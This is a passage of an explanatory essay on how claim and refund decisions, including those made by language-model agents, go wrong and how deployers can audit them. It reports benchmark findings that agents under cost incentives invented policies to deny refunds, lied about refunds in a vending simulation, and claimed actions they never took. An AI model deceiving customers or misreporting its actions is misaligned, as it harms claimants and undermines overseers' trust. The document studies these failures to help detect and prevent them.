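The deadline for a decision should run from the day the claim arrives. The agent can make one request that lists everything it needs, and that request can pause the deadline for a fixed number of days. If the claimant doesn't reply, the agent should decide on the evidence it has or pass the case to a person, and never deny the claim just because the claimant didn't reply.

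A doubt about identity needs a different default, because a thief could simply wait for an automatic payment. The hold continues past the deadline, but a staff member must then contact the claimant and offer another way to prove their identity, such as an office visit. New medical treatment is another exception, because a wrongful grant can hurt the patient. A request still undecided at the deadline should go to an independent clinician, who should also have a short deadline.

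Caps should apply across claims as well as to each one. A $50 limit per claim does little to limit losses to a forger who files 5,000 claims, so the agent should stop paying automatically when many claims share a bank account, a device or a receipt template. Staff can hold those claims without freezing everyone else's.

When a missed deadline triggers payment, a busy payer also has a reason to deny doubtful claims the day before. If denials cluster just before the deadline, the deployer should have someone else recheck them.

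## How language-model agents lean, and what shifts them

A grant threshold is useful only if the agent follows it. A statistical scoring system does, because someone has to enter the cutoff, but a language-model agent rarely has one. Its instructions might be to follow the returns policy, be friendly and avoid unnecessary refunds. It then reads the file, talks to the claimant and picks an outcome.

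The agent still behaves as if it had a threshold, and the deployer can estimate it. Suppose a shop has checked enough old claims to know that 40% of those with one kind of evidence were valid, and 60% of those with another. If the agent refuses most claims of the first kind and grants most of the second, its working threshold is around 0.5. If the shop's costs imply a threshold of 0.2, as in the earlier example, this agent is much too strict. Training, instructions, the tone the deployer asks for and the claimant's behaviour can all move the working threshold, often without anyone intending it.

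### Agents under pressure to keep the money

The most direct evidence on the effect of instructions comes from KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. It tests 18 models as a company's service agent in 112 cases covering eight kinds of dispute, including shop refunds, tenants' deposits and health-insurance claims. A written law or company policy settles each case. The customer is entitled to the remedy in 64 cases and not in the other 48.

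Before each conversation, the model answers a factual question about what the customer is entitled to, with no customer present and nothing at stake. The main results cover only cases where the customer is entitled and the model answered correctly, so ignorance can't explain a later denial of the entitlement.

These preliminary answers also show how the models lean without any pressure. Of the 16 models with published results, 14 were better at recognising valid claims than invalid ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised every valid claim, but GPT-5.5 misjudged about 6% of the invalid ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged one in eight. Grok 4.3 leaned the other way, misjudging 10% of the valid claims and 2% of the invalid ones. The invalid claims may have been harder to judge, but these answers show no general tendency to refuse.

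The model then receives private instructions and talks to a simulated customer. One version of the instructions asks it to resolve the request accurately and according to policy. A second gives it a business reason to withhold the remedy but doesn't mention lying. In the shop-refund cases, for example, the model is told that cash refunds count against its record and that it should avoid one "by any means available to you in the conversation". A third version tells the model to deny the entitlement and make up a reason.

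The table shows how often some of the models made a false claim to a customer who was entitled to the remedy.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Incentive to withhold | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Under 1% | 13% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Under 1% | 38% | 86% |
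| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2% | 53% | 86% |

On average, the 18 models lied in about 25% of cases with the incentive and 69% with the instruction to lie. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost never lied under neutral instructions but did so in more than half of cases with only the incentive, so its behaviour depended heavily on a paragraph that a deployer could have left out. Newer models weren't always more honest, since Gemini 3.5 Flash lied three times as often under the incentive as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

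The incentive was an instruction to avoid a refund by any means, which is close to telling the agent to deny the refund, so a mild reminder about costs might have much less effect.

The percentages also count false statements, so they leave out wrongful denials made without a false reason. In about a third of the conversations where an agent lied under the incentive, it also told the customer about the remedy at some point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 53% therefore suggests how much pressure can change an agent's behavior, but its rate of wrongful denials could be higher or lower.

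Most of the lies involved an invented policy. In one conversation, a customer wanted a refund to a Visa card for a charging station that had arrived without its power adapter. The agent, which ran on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, cited a nonexistent store-credit rule for customers closing their accounts.

Among the 11 models that lied most readily, sceptical customers caught 72% of the lies told under the incentive, while trusting customers caught 32%. Another language model played the customers and was instructed to accept plausible explanations when playing a trusting one, so the benchmark's design accounts for some of this gap. The agents lied about equally often to both groups, in roughly 38% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied successfully in about 8% of cases with sceptical customers and about 25% with trusting ones. A deployer that relies on complaints to find such lies will hear mostly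 from customers who check what they are told.

### Refunds in a simulated vending business

A general profit target can have a similar effect, even if it never mentions refunds. In Vending-Bench, a simulation built by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, well ahead of its rivals. Inc. quoted Andon Labs as saying the model's methods included "lying to customers about refunds". In one case it offered a customer $3.50, then reconsidered and didn't pay.

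Later Claude models improved and then slipped back. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no such deception by Opus 4.8, which also performed worse as a business. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 "a step back toward the earlier models". Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Claude Opus 5 then made a record profit of $11,182 and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it paid customers only $8.54 across six runs.

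The $8.54 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the customers were entitled to. But the changes from one model to the next matter to anyone who upgrades an agent. A shop that tested its agent on Opus 4.8 and then switched to Opus 5 could have changed how it treated customers without changing its instructions.

The unpaid $3.50 also shows why a deployer should check payment records as well as transcripts. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 12 everyday tasks, including refunds, and also noticed mismatches between what the agents claimed and what they did. An auditor who read only the conversation would record a promised refund as a grant even if the customer had not been paid.

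### When a policy has more than one reasonable reading

KnownLieBench uses cases with a right answer, but many refund requests fall under a policy that reasonable people could read differently. For *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 return requests that depend on unclear clauses in Amazon's returns policy. The policy requires items to be in "original or unused condition", for example, but doesn't specify whether headphones still count as unused after a two-hour test. They paired each request with ten customer personalities to create 400 scenarios.

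GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3.6 model each handled every scenario in conversation with a simulated customer. The possible outcomes included a full or partial refund, a replacement, a denial and a transfer to a person. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios, and they reached four different outcomes in 13.3%.

The 4.2% figure overstates how much the models disagreed, because it requires four answers to match at once. In a smaller sample, two models from different developers gave the same answer about 27% of the time on average. Each model's answers also varied between runs when Borkakoty and colleagues ran it three times on 98 scenarios and compared the runs in pairs.

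| Model | Share of paired runs with the same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6 | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% |

If a model had picked outcomes at random, weighted by how often each occurred across the study, two runs would have matched about 20% of the time. On these unclear requests, gpt-oss-120b's match rate was not far from that. Some of the inconsistency arose because the simulated customers' messages also varied between runs.

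DRIP-R can't measure wrongful denials, because its requests have no single right answer. Human reviewers of ten requests found three to five plausible outcomes for each, and disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten. The problem is that an inconsistent agent favours customers who keep asking over those who accept the first answer. About 18% of the conversations ended in a denial, and if those denials fell at random, a customer who asked twice would have only about a 3% chance of being refused both times.

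The study also gave the agents five personas, ranging from "direct" to "very helpful". All four models denied the most requests with the direct persona and the fewest with the very helpful one. As denials fell, some models granted more refunds and others passed more cases to a person.

The personas covered how to decide as well as what tone to use, so this result doesn't show that a friendly tone makes an agent generous. The direct agent was supposed to apply the policy strictly, while the very helpful one could bend small rules. A deployer can give separate instructions for manner and for decisions, so that the agent is warm and equally strict with everyone. Otherwise an agent trying to be helpful may promise an exception that the company has to honour, just as Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt.

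Customers' personalities had much smaller effects. Anxious and outgoing customers got slightly better results relative to the company's interests, and agreeable ones got slightly worse results. The strongest correlation, for anxious customers, was 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in results. The study had only ten personalities, so another trait of one or two of them could have produced the pattern. These results are weak evidence that agents reward difficult customers, but a deployer can easily test its own agent for this.

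### Do models prefer to say no?

Research on moral dilemmas suggests that some models have a more basic lean toward inaction or the word "no". In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of the models, though not GPT-4o, also tended to answer "no" even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. The study did not find this tendency in people.

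If an agent that decides claims had the same preference for doing nothing, the effect would depend on the default. Inaction leaves a new claim unpaid and lets an existing benefit continue, so the agent might refuse a new applicant but keep paying a current recipient whose evidence is identical.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this preference in *OMIT the Action* with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car can kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will act only if the driver says to, and in the second, the friend will act unless the driver objects. If a model answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?", the friend kills the deer only in the second version, where that is the default.

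Eight models chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma in 6% to 55% of the pairs, depending on the model. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family (11% against 49% for two sizes of Llama 3.1). These figures probably overstate the problem for current agents, since Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas likely to reveal the bias, and most of the models were small or old. The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose to act in both versions 23% of the time, which is the opposite bias.

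Asking a model to state the relevant moral principle before answering reduced the preference for inaction. Asking for a tentative answer first, and then for arguments against it, strengthened the preference on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that begins with "do nothing" then justifies it. A claims agent should therefore probably state the rule and the evidence before deciding, although Lee and colleagues did not test this on claims.

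The bias toward "no" comes partly from the word itself. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers from ten frontier models, separately varying the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias toward "no" of 0.91, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Nearly all of this came from the word "no" and its position among the options. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with "A" and "B" and balanced the order, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed.

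GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. With its reasoning effort set to none, it looked almost neutral in an ordinary yes-or-no test, but with the neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever was proposed. Several other recent models showed a smaller pull in the same direction. An agent built on such a model might lean toward granting a claim if it is instructed to answer "Should we approve this claim?" and toward denying it if the question is "Should we refuse it?"

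Huang found that the wording mattered most when a model was close to evenly split between answers, and hardly at all when it clearly favored one answer. An agent may therefore handle obvious claims well in any format, while its decisions on doubtful claims still depend on the wording.

One remedy is to let the model explain its decision in its own words and have a second model classify the answer. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of such answers, and the decisions matched the models' ratings of the same options fairly closely. For claims, the deployer could go further and ask the agent only for the probability that the claimant is entitled, then have ordinary software apply the threshold, as in the earlier exam-question experiment.

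The dilemmas can't show how strong these effects are when an agent decides an insurance claim or a refund. *InsClaimBench* is closer to those decisions, but its main accuracy figure for payouts counts wrongful grants and wrongful denials together, so it doesn't show which way the models lean.

### Clearer rules, neutral incentives and hard limits

When a deployer leaves a clause unclear, the agent has to decide in each case whether to read it in favor of granting or denying. A shop could settle the headphones question by writing that electronics still count as unused if the customer has only tested them, they show no wear and every part is in the box. The policy's owner can then choose how generous to be, and customers can read the rule before they buy.

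DRIP-R offers some support for this. Borkakoty and colleagues reran 80 scenarios after adding clarifications to the policy, and the average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. They also tried a rigid rule that fixed the outcome, but it scored worse on average than the clarified policy on every measure because it sometimes forced an outcome that contradicted the agent's own reasoning. A language model gave the scores, which measure how well the agent justified its decisions and handled the conversation. They don't show whether the clearer policy made outcomes more consistent.

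The deployer should also keep concerns about cost out of the agent's instructions. In KnownLieBench, one neutral sentence about following the policy kept false claims to about 2% or less for all 16 models with published results. A shop that is losing too much money on refunds can raise its grant threshold or openly change its policy. If it instead tells the agent that refunds count against the agent's record, some models will invent a rule to avoid paying.

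Targets that favour the customer deserve the same caution as those that favour the company, because neither kind is evidence of whether a claim is valid. KnownLieBench applied pressure only in the company's interest, but an agent instructed to maximise customer ratings has a reason to grant invalid claims.

Spending limits belong in the payment software because an agent can ignore a limit in its instructions. The simulated support desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) has a refund tool that will pay even if the agent never checked whether the customer was eligible, "exactly as a real payments API would". A deployer can make the tool reject any refund that exceeds a set amount or lacks a recorded eligibility check.

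Spending limits guard only against wrongful grants. To guard against wrongful denials, the software could require the agent to cite the clause it relies on and reject any clause that isn't in the policy. In seven of KnownLieBench's eight kinds of dispute, at least 82% of the lies involved misstating the policy, so this check might catch many of them. It wouldn't catch an agent that cites a real clause and applies it wrongly.

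### Sending the same claim twice

A deployer can best test an agent's lean by submitting the same claim twice, with one change that shouldn't matter, and comparing the decisions. To test the effect of manner, for example, the claimant could be polite in one version and angry in the other. Both versions need the same documents and the same answers to the agent's questions, because otherwise the angry claimant may do better only by supplying more evidence.

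An agent can decide the same case differently on different runs, so some pairs will differ by chance, and the deployer should look at which way they differ. Suppose a shop runs 500 pairs and 40 of them get different decisions. In 30 of the 40, the agent grants the angry claimant's request and denies the polite one's, and in the other 10 it does the reverse. If manner made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur in about one test in 450. Angry claimants received 20 more grants than polite ones, a difference of 4 percentage points. A split of 22 to 18 would be no evidence of favouritism, though it would still be a problem that 40 pairs got different decisions on the same facts.

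Pairs can also expose a weak checker. Mohammadi asked a language model to find faulty refund conversations using only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the fault-free versions just as often, so it could not tell the two apart. When the same model checked every step, it caught all the faults of those four kinds and flagged none of 100 fault-free runs.

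A deployer can use the same method for most of the influences described above:

| What changes | What a one-sided difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Polite or angry claimant | The agent rewards pressure |
| Fluent or broken English | The agent treats language as evidence |
| "Should we approve?" or "Should we refuse?" | The wording is deciding doubtful claims |
| New claim or renewal, with the same evidence | The agent prefers whatever happens by default |
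| With or without a note about costs | The incentive is moving the threshold |

The pairs should include many doubtful claims, since an agent may treat everyone alike when the answer is obvious. The deployer can rerun the set whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the policy. When two versions of a claim get different decisions, at least one decision is usually wrong, but someone has to read the file to find out which.

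## Measuring wrongful grants and wrongful denials

An agent can pass every paired test and still be wrong, because it may make the same mistake on two identical claims. To find out how often it errs, the deployer needs people to review a sample of its real cases and decide them again. This is easier for grants than for denials.

Auditors can look for wrongful grants by checking a sample of payments from the ledger, where each has an amount, a date and a recipient. Wrongful denials are harder to find because they leave no payment to trace, only a closed file. If the claimant gave up halfway, that file may not contain a decision, and if a chatbot talked someone out of applying, there is no file. Appeals reveal some of these errors, but most people don't appeal.

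### What official statistics count

US law defines an improper payment as one that an agency shouldn't have made or that it made in the wrong amount. *Improper Payments*, published by the Government Accountability Office in April 2026, puts the federal total at about $186 billion for the 2025 fiscal year, including $153.1 billion in overpayments and $10.0 billion in underpayments. If a household gets $200 instead of the $300 it is owed, the total includes the missing $100, but it leaves out households that were wrongly refused, because the agency paid them nothing.

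The total also includes $14.3 billion in payments that agencies couldn't classify as proper or improper, usually because documents were missing. An agency therefore has an error to report when it pays without enough proof on file, but not when it refuses people by demanding too much proof.

GAO lists an improper payment rate of 14.9%, or $5.6 billion, for unemployment insurance. State investigators check a random sample of paid claims each week for the Labor Department's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme. The programme also audits denials, which is unusual. It takes separate samples of workers who hadn't earned enough, workers who lost their job for a disqualifying reason, and workers who broke a continuing rule, such as the duty to look for work. The 14.9% doesn't include the results of these denial audits. A state typically checks about 150 denials of each kind a year, so its estimated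 error rate for one kind can easily be off by five percentage points. Neither the paid-claim audit nor the denial audit covers claims still waiting for a decision or workers who never filed.

SNAP, the food assistance programme, also has two measures. The payment error rate covers households that received benefits. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reports a rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, divide this into 9.28% overpaid and 1.33% underpaid, and note that most overpayments went to households that qualified for a smaller amount. The rate leaves out small errors. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Error Tolerance Threshold for FY 2026* (2025) sets the cutoff at $58, so a state could underpay a family by $50 every month without affecting its error rate.

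The other SNAP measure is the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which covers denials, terminations and suspensions. It was 43.81% in fiscal 2024, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). In state-reported figures for the first nine months of fiscal 2025, it was 38.52%, according to the North Carolina health department's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2025).

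The earlier figure of 45% for improper denials in 2023 was that year's CAPER, which includes procedural faults. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* shows that the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17% of cases. Some of the procedural faults may still have led to people losing benefits. States mishandled 17% of their requests for proof, and a household that never got a clear request can't easily send the right document.

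Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also samples benefits already in payment. It estimated that overpayments came to 3.3% of its benefit spending in the year to March 2025, and underpayments to 0.4%. The underpayment figure covers only the department's own mistakes. The department has a separate category, "unfulfilled eligibility", for extra money people could have had if they had reported a change, such as a worsening disability. It also uses household surveys to estimate how many people never claim the benefits they are entitled to, including about a third of those eligible for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. These figures are more complete than the American ones, but none of them measures how many refusals were wrong.

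### Penalties for only one kind of error

A 2025 federal law will make many states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits from October 2027. The federal government previously paid all of it. A state with a payment error rate below 6% will pay nothing. The state's share is 5% of benefits if the rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% above that. States with rates of 13.33% or higher will start paying later. Bergh and Rosenbaum, who work for a think tank that opposes the law, estimate that states will pay roughly $9 billion in total in the first year. They also point out that wrongful denials carry no comparable penalty. Bonuses for good performance might have offset this, but Congress abolished them in 2018, according to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026).

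A state can therefore save money by discouraging the households whose benefits are hardest to calculate. Suppose a state pays out $1 billion a year in benefits and gets $90 million of it wrong, an error rate of 9%. Households with irregular earnings receive $200 million of that and account for $50 million of the errors. If new paperwork drives away half of those households, the state pays out $900 million and gets $65 million wrong, so its error rate falls to 7.2%. Its own bill falls from $100 million (10% of $1 billion) to $45 million (5% of $900 million), even if its staff are no more accurate and every household that left was entitled to help.

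The two official measures can also rank states very differently:

| State | Payment error rate, fiscal 2025 | CAPER, October 2024 to June 2025 | Share of benefits the state would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 2.47% | 5.40% | None |
| Kentucky | 4.70% | 41.35% | None |
| New Jersey | 6.86% | 25.87% | 5% |
| Massachusetts | 12.49% | 16.33% | 15% |
| Georgia | 15.21% | 75.76% | Delayed |

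Massachusetts faces a bill of about $350 million and Kentucky faces none, although Kentucky mishandled a far larger share of its denials and terminations. Some of Kentucky's errors were presumably procedural. South Dakota did well on both measures. New Jersey more than halved its payment error rate in a year, from 14.33%, and its CAPER fell too. A state can evidently reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, but the law rewards it only for reducing payment errors.

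It is too early to know how much the law has increased wrongful denials. More than 4.5 million people had left SNAP by July 2026, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum. In *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*, Corinth (2026) notes that the number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026 while unemployment rose slightly, so a better job market probably doesn't explain the drop. But the law also expanded work requirements and excluded some refugees, so some of those who left no longer qualified. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, points out that the 2025 error rates mostly describe decisions made before the law passed, so they don't help much.

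The most worrying evidence comes from Arizona, where the caseload fell by more than half in the ten months after the state began demanding much more documentation. Some applicants reported having to find someone to sign a statement that nobody else lived in their home. The state no longer requires proof of who lives in the household unless there is reason for doubt. Arizona had also laid off hundreds of eligibility workers shortly before, so the penalty can't explain the whole fall.

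Defenders of the law have a reasonable argument too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* argues that many of the mistakes are correctable and that states finally have a financial reason to correct them. Boccia and Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, object to letting high-error states keep passing the cost to federal taxpayers. A state that spends only federal money on benefits does have little reason to be careful, but a penalty for wrongful denials would make states careful about those as well. The farm bill that a Senate committee approved in 2026 would delay cost-sharing until October 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill*, but a delay alone wouldn't change the incentive.

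The penalty also depends partly on luck. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, found that random variation alone would make states' bills fluctuate considerably from year to year. If a state's true error rate is 8% and its audit has a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points, the measured rate could be from 6.5% to 9.5%, and the state could owe 5% or 10% of its benefits.

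A company can create the same incentive by reporting losses from wrongful grants every month and never counting wrongful denials. Research on better tools may also cover only one kind of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling*, a planned trial of 2,500 Connecticut households, includes only households that the state has just approved or renewed. A better scorecard shows the measures together. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report*, for example, lists goals for payment errors, the case and procedural error rate (CAPER) and speed.

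### Redeciding a random sample

Suppose an agent makes 45,000 grants and 5,000 denials a year. The auditor should sample 400 grants and 400 denials separately, because a single random sample of 800 decisions would contain only about 80 denials, too few for a useful estimate of the wrongful denial rate.

The cases to be checked have to be picked at random. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?*, a guide for states, also describes picking SNAP cases by flagging features such as a large household or by scoring each case for its risk of error. These targeted methods find more mistakes per hour of staff time, but the error rate among risky cases is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest. A deployer can use both random and targeted checks as long as it keeps the results separate.

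Reviewers shouldn't see what the agent decided, because a tired reviewer will find it easier to agree than to start again. Each case then goes through these steps:

1. Staff remove the agent's decision, its explanation and any later messages, and mix the grants with the denials.
2. A reviewer decides the claim from the evidence the agent had, and records the answer.
3. The reviewer looks for missing facts, for example by calling the claimant or an employer, and decides again.
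4. A second reviewer independently redecides some of the cases.

The reviewer has to settle the answer in step 2 before anyone calls the claimant, because the claimant may mention the outcome. If the reviewer agrees with the agent in step 2 but not in step 3, the agent judged the file correctly but failed to ask for the right evidence. Step 4 resembles the SNAP system, in which federal staff check some of each state's reviews (FRAC, 2026).

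If the reviewers find that 52 of the 400 denials were wrong, the estimate is 13%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share found wrong (0.13) and n is the number of cases (400), which gives 3.3 percentage points. The true share is probably between 9.7% and 16.3%. If 12 of the 400 grants were also wrong, the year's results look like this:

| | Grants | Denials |
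|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the year | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Share wrong | 3%, give or take 1.7 points | 13%, give or take 3.3 points |
| Estimated number wrong | 1,350 | 650 |
| Harm per error, from the earlier example | $100 | $400 |
| Total harm | $135,000 | $260,000 |

The agent makes twice as many wrongful grants as wrongful denials, but the denials do almost twice as much harm. Combining the two samples also gives the error rates that claimants face. The agent denied roughly 1.5% of the year's valid claims (about 44,300) and granted about 24% of the invalid ones (5,700).

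These totals don't show whether the agent is too strict, because the grant threshold affects only doubtful claims. To check, the auditor can draw 100 extra denials that the agent scored just below the threshold. If the agent can only grant or deny and the threshold is 0.2, about 20 of them should be valid. If 45 are, the agent is denying claims it should grant, probably because its estimates are too low.

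Reviewers' own mistakes can badly distort the results when wrongful decisions are rare. If 9% of denials were wrong and reviewers misjudged 5% of cases in each direction, they would call about 13% of denials wrong, because most denials are correct and they would mark some of those as wrong. A larger sample doesn't fix this, so a third person should settle the cases on which two reviewers disagree.

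### Cases that never reached a decision

Neither sample covers claimants who gave up or are still waiting. The auditor needs a third sample, drawn from claims that people withdrew or stopped pursuing, files the agent closed as incomplete, and conversations where someone asked about a payment but never filed a claim. Staff then have to contact these people to find out whether they were entitled to anything.

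Many people who abandoned their cases won't answer, so the report should show how much the result could change if they had. Suppose staff sample 200 abandoned cases, reach 120 people and find that 30 were entitled. That is 25% of those reached, but the share of the whole sample could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 80 were entitled, to 55%, if all of them were. Reporting only the 25% would hide this uncertainty. A few home visits or checks against payroll records could narrow the range more than another hundred emails to people who haven't replied.

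The deployer should publish how long it takes to pay valid claims, including the slowest tenth. It should count from the day each claim arrived and include claims that are still open. Otherwise, the average time can fall because the agent leaves its hardest cases undecided.

### How many cases a small group needs

An overall error rate of 13% could hide a 30% rate among people who file in Spanish or send paper records. If such a group makes up 5% of denials, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of its cases. The margin of error for 20 cases is about 15 points, so the estimate for that group would be almost useless.

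To estimate a rate of about 13% to within 5 percentage points, the auditor needs around 174 cases from the group. Because the group makes up only 5% of denials, a general random sample would need almost 3,500 denials to include that many. The auditor can review far fewer by drawing the 174 directly from the group's denials, then giving the group its 5% weight when calculating the overall rate.

Comparing two groups takes more cases, since both estimates are uncertain. The table shows how many denials the auditor needs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

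| Error rates in the two groups | Cases needed from each |
|---|---|
| 13% and 26% | About 140 |
| 13% and 20% | About 440 |
| 13% and 18% | About 820 |

If a group has only 100 denials a year, the auditor should review all of them and combine several years if necessary. A finding of "no significant difference" means little if the sample was too small to reveal any but a very large difference. But if the auditor tests 20 groups that the agent treats equally, about one will show a "significant" gap by chance. The auditor should therefore check any surprising gap on a fresh sample before anyone changes the agent.

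The auditor should compare wrongful grants as well. If one group has more wrongful denials and fewer wrongful grants than another, the agent is stricter with that group. If it has more of both, the agent probably reads that group's evidence badly, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

### Warning signs between audits

An annual audit is too slow to catch a fault that an upgrade introduced last week. SNAP's official rates arrive even later, since the final payment error rates for the year that ended in September 2026 aren't due until June 2027. In the meantime, a deployer can watch signals that are easier to collect, though each one may have an innocent explanation.

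| Sign | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The approval rate suddenly shifts | A new model or instruction has moved the threshold | Different people are applying |
| Denials cluster on one rule | The agent misreads a clause or a data feed has failed | The rule has just changed |
| The same people keep contacting the agent | It isn't answering or keeps asking for documents | The claims are complicated |
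| People reapply and succeed soon after a denial | The first denial was wrong | Their circumstances changed |
| More files close as incomplete | A request is unclear or impossible to meet | More people are filing by mistake |
| Many grants rest on similar evidence | Someone is copying a forgery | They bought the same faulty product |

Some agencies already publish the figures needed for the first check. Louisiana DCFS's *State Fiscal Year Totals 2025* shows that the state's welfare department approved 55.42% of SNAP applications in July 2025 and rejected 44.58%. The deployer has to allow for ordinary variation in these rates. If an agent normally approves 90% of 1,000 claims a week, the weekly rate will usually stay between 88% and 92% if nothing has changed, but a drop to 86% needs an explanation. Wrongful grants and wrongful denials can also rise together, so a steady rate doesn't prove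 that the agent is deciding correctly.

Repeat claims are especially informative when people lose a benefit they already had. SNAP officials call it "churn" when a household drops out and returns within a few months, often because of paperwork. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that Illinois and Georgia now make most households prove their eligibility twice as often, which is likely to increase churn. An agent that closes such a case and reopens it two months later may record two correct decisions, even though the family went two months without help.

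When a signal appears, the deployer should immediately review about 50 of the affected files. If 20 of 50 denials under one rule are wrong, the estimated error rate is 40%, give or take about 14 points. That is precise enough to justify stopping the agent from using the rule and reopening every case it denied under it since the problem began.

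## How claimants appeal and how payers take money back

Claimants and payers can also challenge individual decisions without waiting for an audit. A claimant who thinks a denial was wrong can appeal, but usually without help and without the disputed money in the meantime. A payer that discovers a wrongful grant can demand repayment, deduct the money from later payments or accuse the recipient of fraud.

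| | Claimant appeals a denial | Payer recovers a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Often a few weeks or months | Often years, and sometimes none |
| Who has to prove the case | Usually the claimant, who must show entitlement | Usually the payer, who must also show intent if it alleges fraud |
| Who has the money meanwhile | Usually the payer | The recipient, until deductions start |
| Resources | Whatever time, documents and help the claimant can find | Staff, records and often the power to deduct |

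Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability, gives claimants one month to challenge a decision. Scotland's equivalent allows 42 days, according to the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review*. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, went back as far as five years to claim debts, and recipients had to disprove them.

### What successful appeals prove

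If claimants appeal 12% of an agent's denials and win 80% of those appeals, 9.6% of all denials are overturned (0.12 × 0.8). Nobody has tested the 88% that weren't appealed, so the true share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all of those were right, to 97.6%, if all were wrong. This range assumes that all the appeal rulings were correct.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
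|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |

So the alleged 90% error rate of nH Predict is compatible with almost any true rate. The families suing UnitedHealth have little direct evidence for the 90% or for the 0.2% appeal rate. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) gives the 90% "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts their clients don't know first-hand. A footnote attributes the 0.2% to a KFF study of marketplace plans, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare. If nH Predict patients appealed as often as Medicare Advantage patients in general, the true error rate could still be anywhere from 10% to 99%.

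In 2019, Medicare Advantage patients appealed 7.5% of refused requests and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, according to KFF. Appeals therefore reversed about 6% of refusals. Using a random sample from the same year, the inspector general estimated that 13% of refusals were wrongful. If both figures describe the same kind of refusal, appeals corrected at most about half of the wrongful ones. They probably corrected fewer, because some appeals succeeded only by supplying a missing document.

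The overturn rate is also a poor way to compare insurers. In 2024 patients won 95.5% of their appeals against Centene and 51% of those against Kaiser, where they appealed only 1.6% of denials. Centene may deny more valid requests, or it may reverse its denials more readily. An insurer that reversed every appealed denial without reviewing it would have an overturn rate of 100%, and would still keep the money it saved by denying patients who didn't appeal.

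A low appeal rate doesn't necessarily mean that claimants are satisfied. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has often pointed out that claimants appealed only 9% of its PIP decisions, according to the campaign group Disability Rights UK. But the department's research found that many people didn't appeal because they were ill, stressed or believed they would lose.

### Who appeals and who gives up

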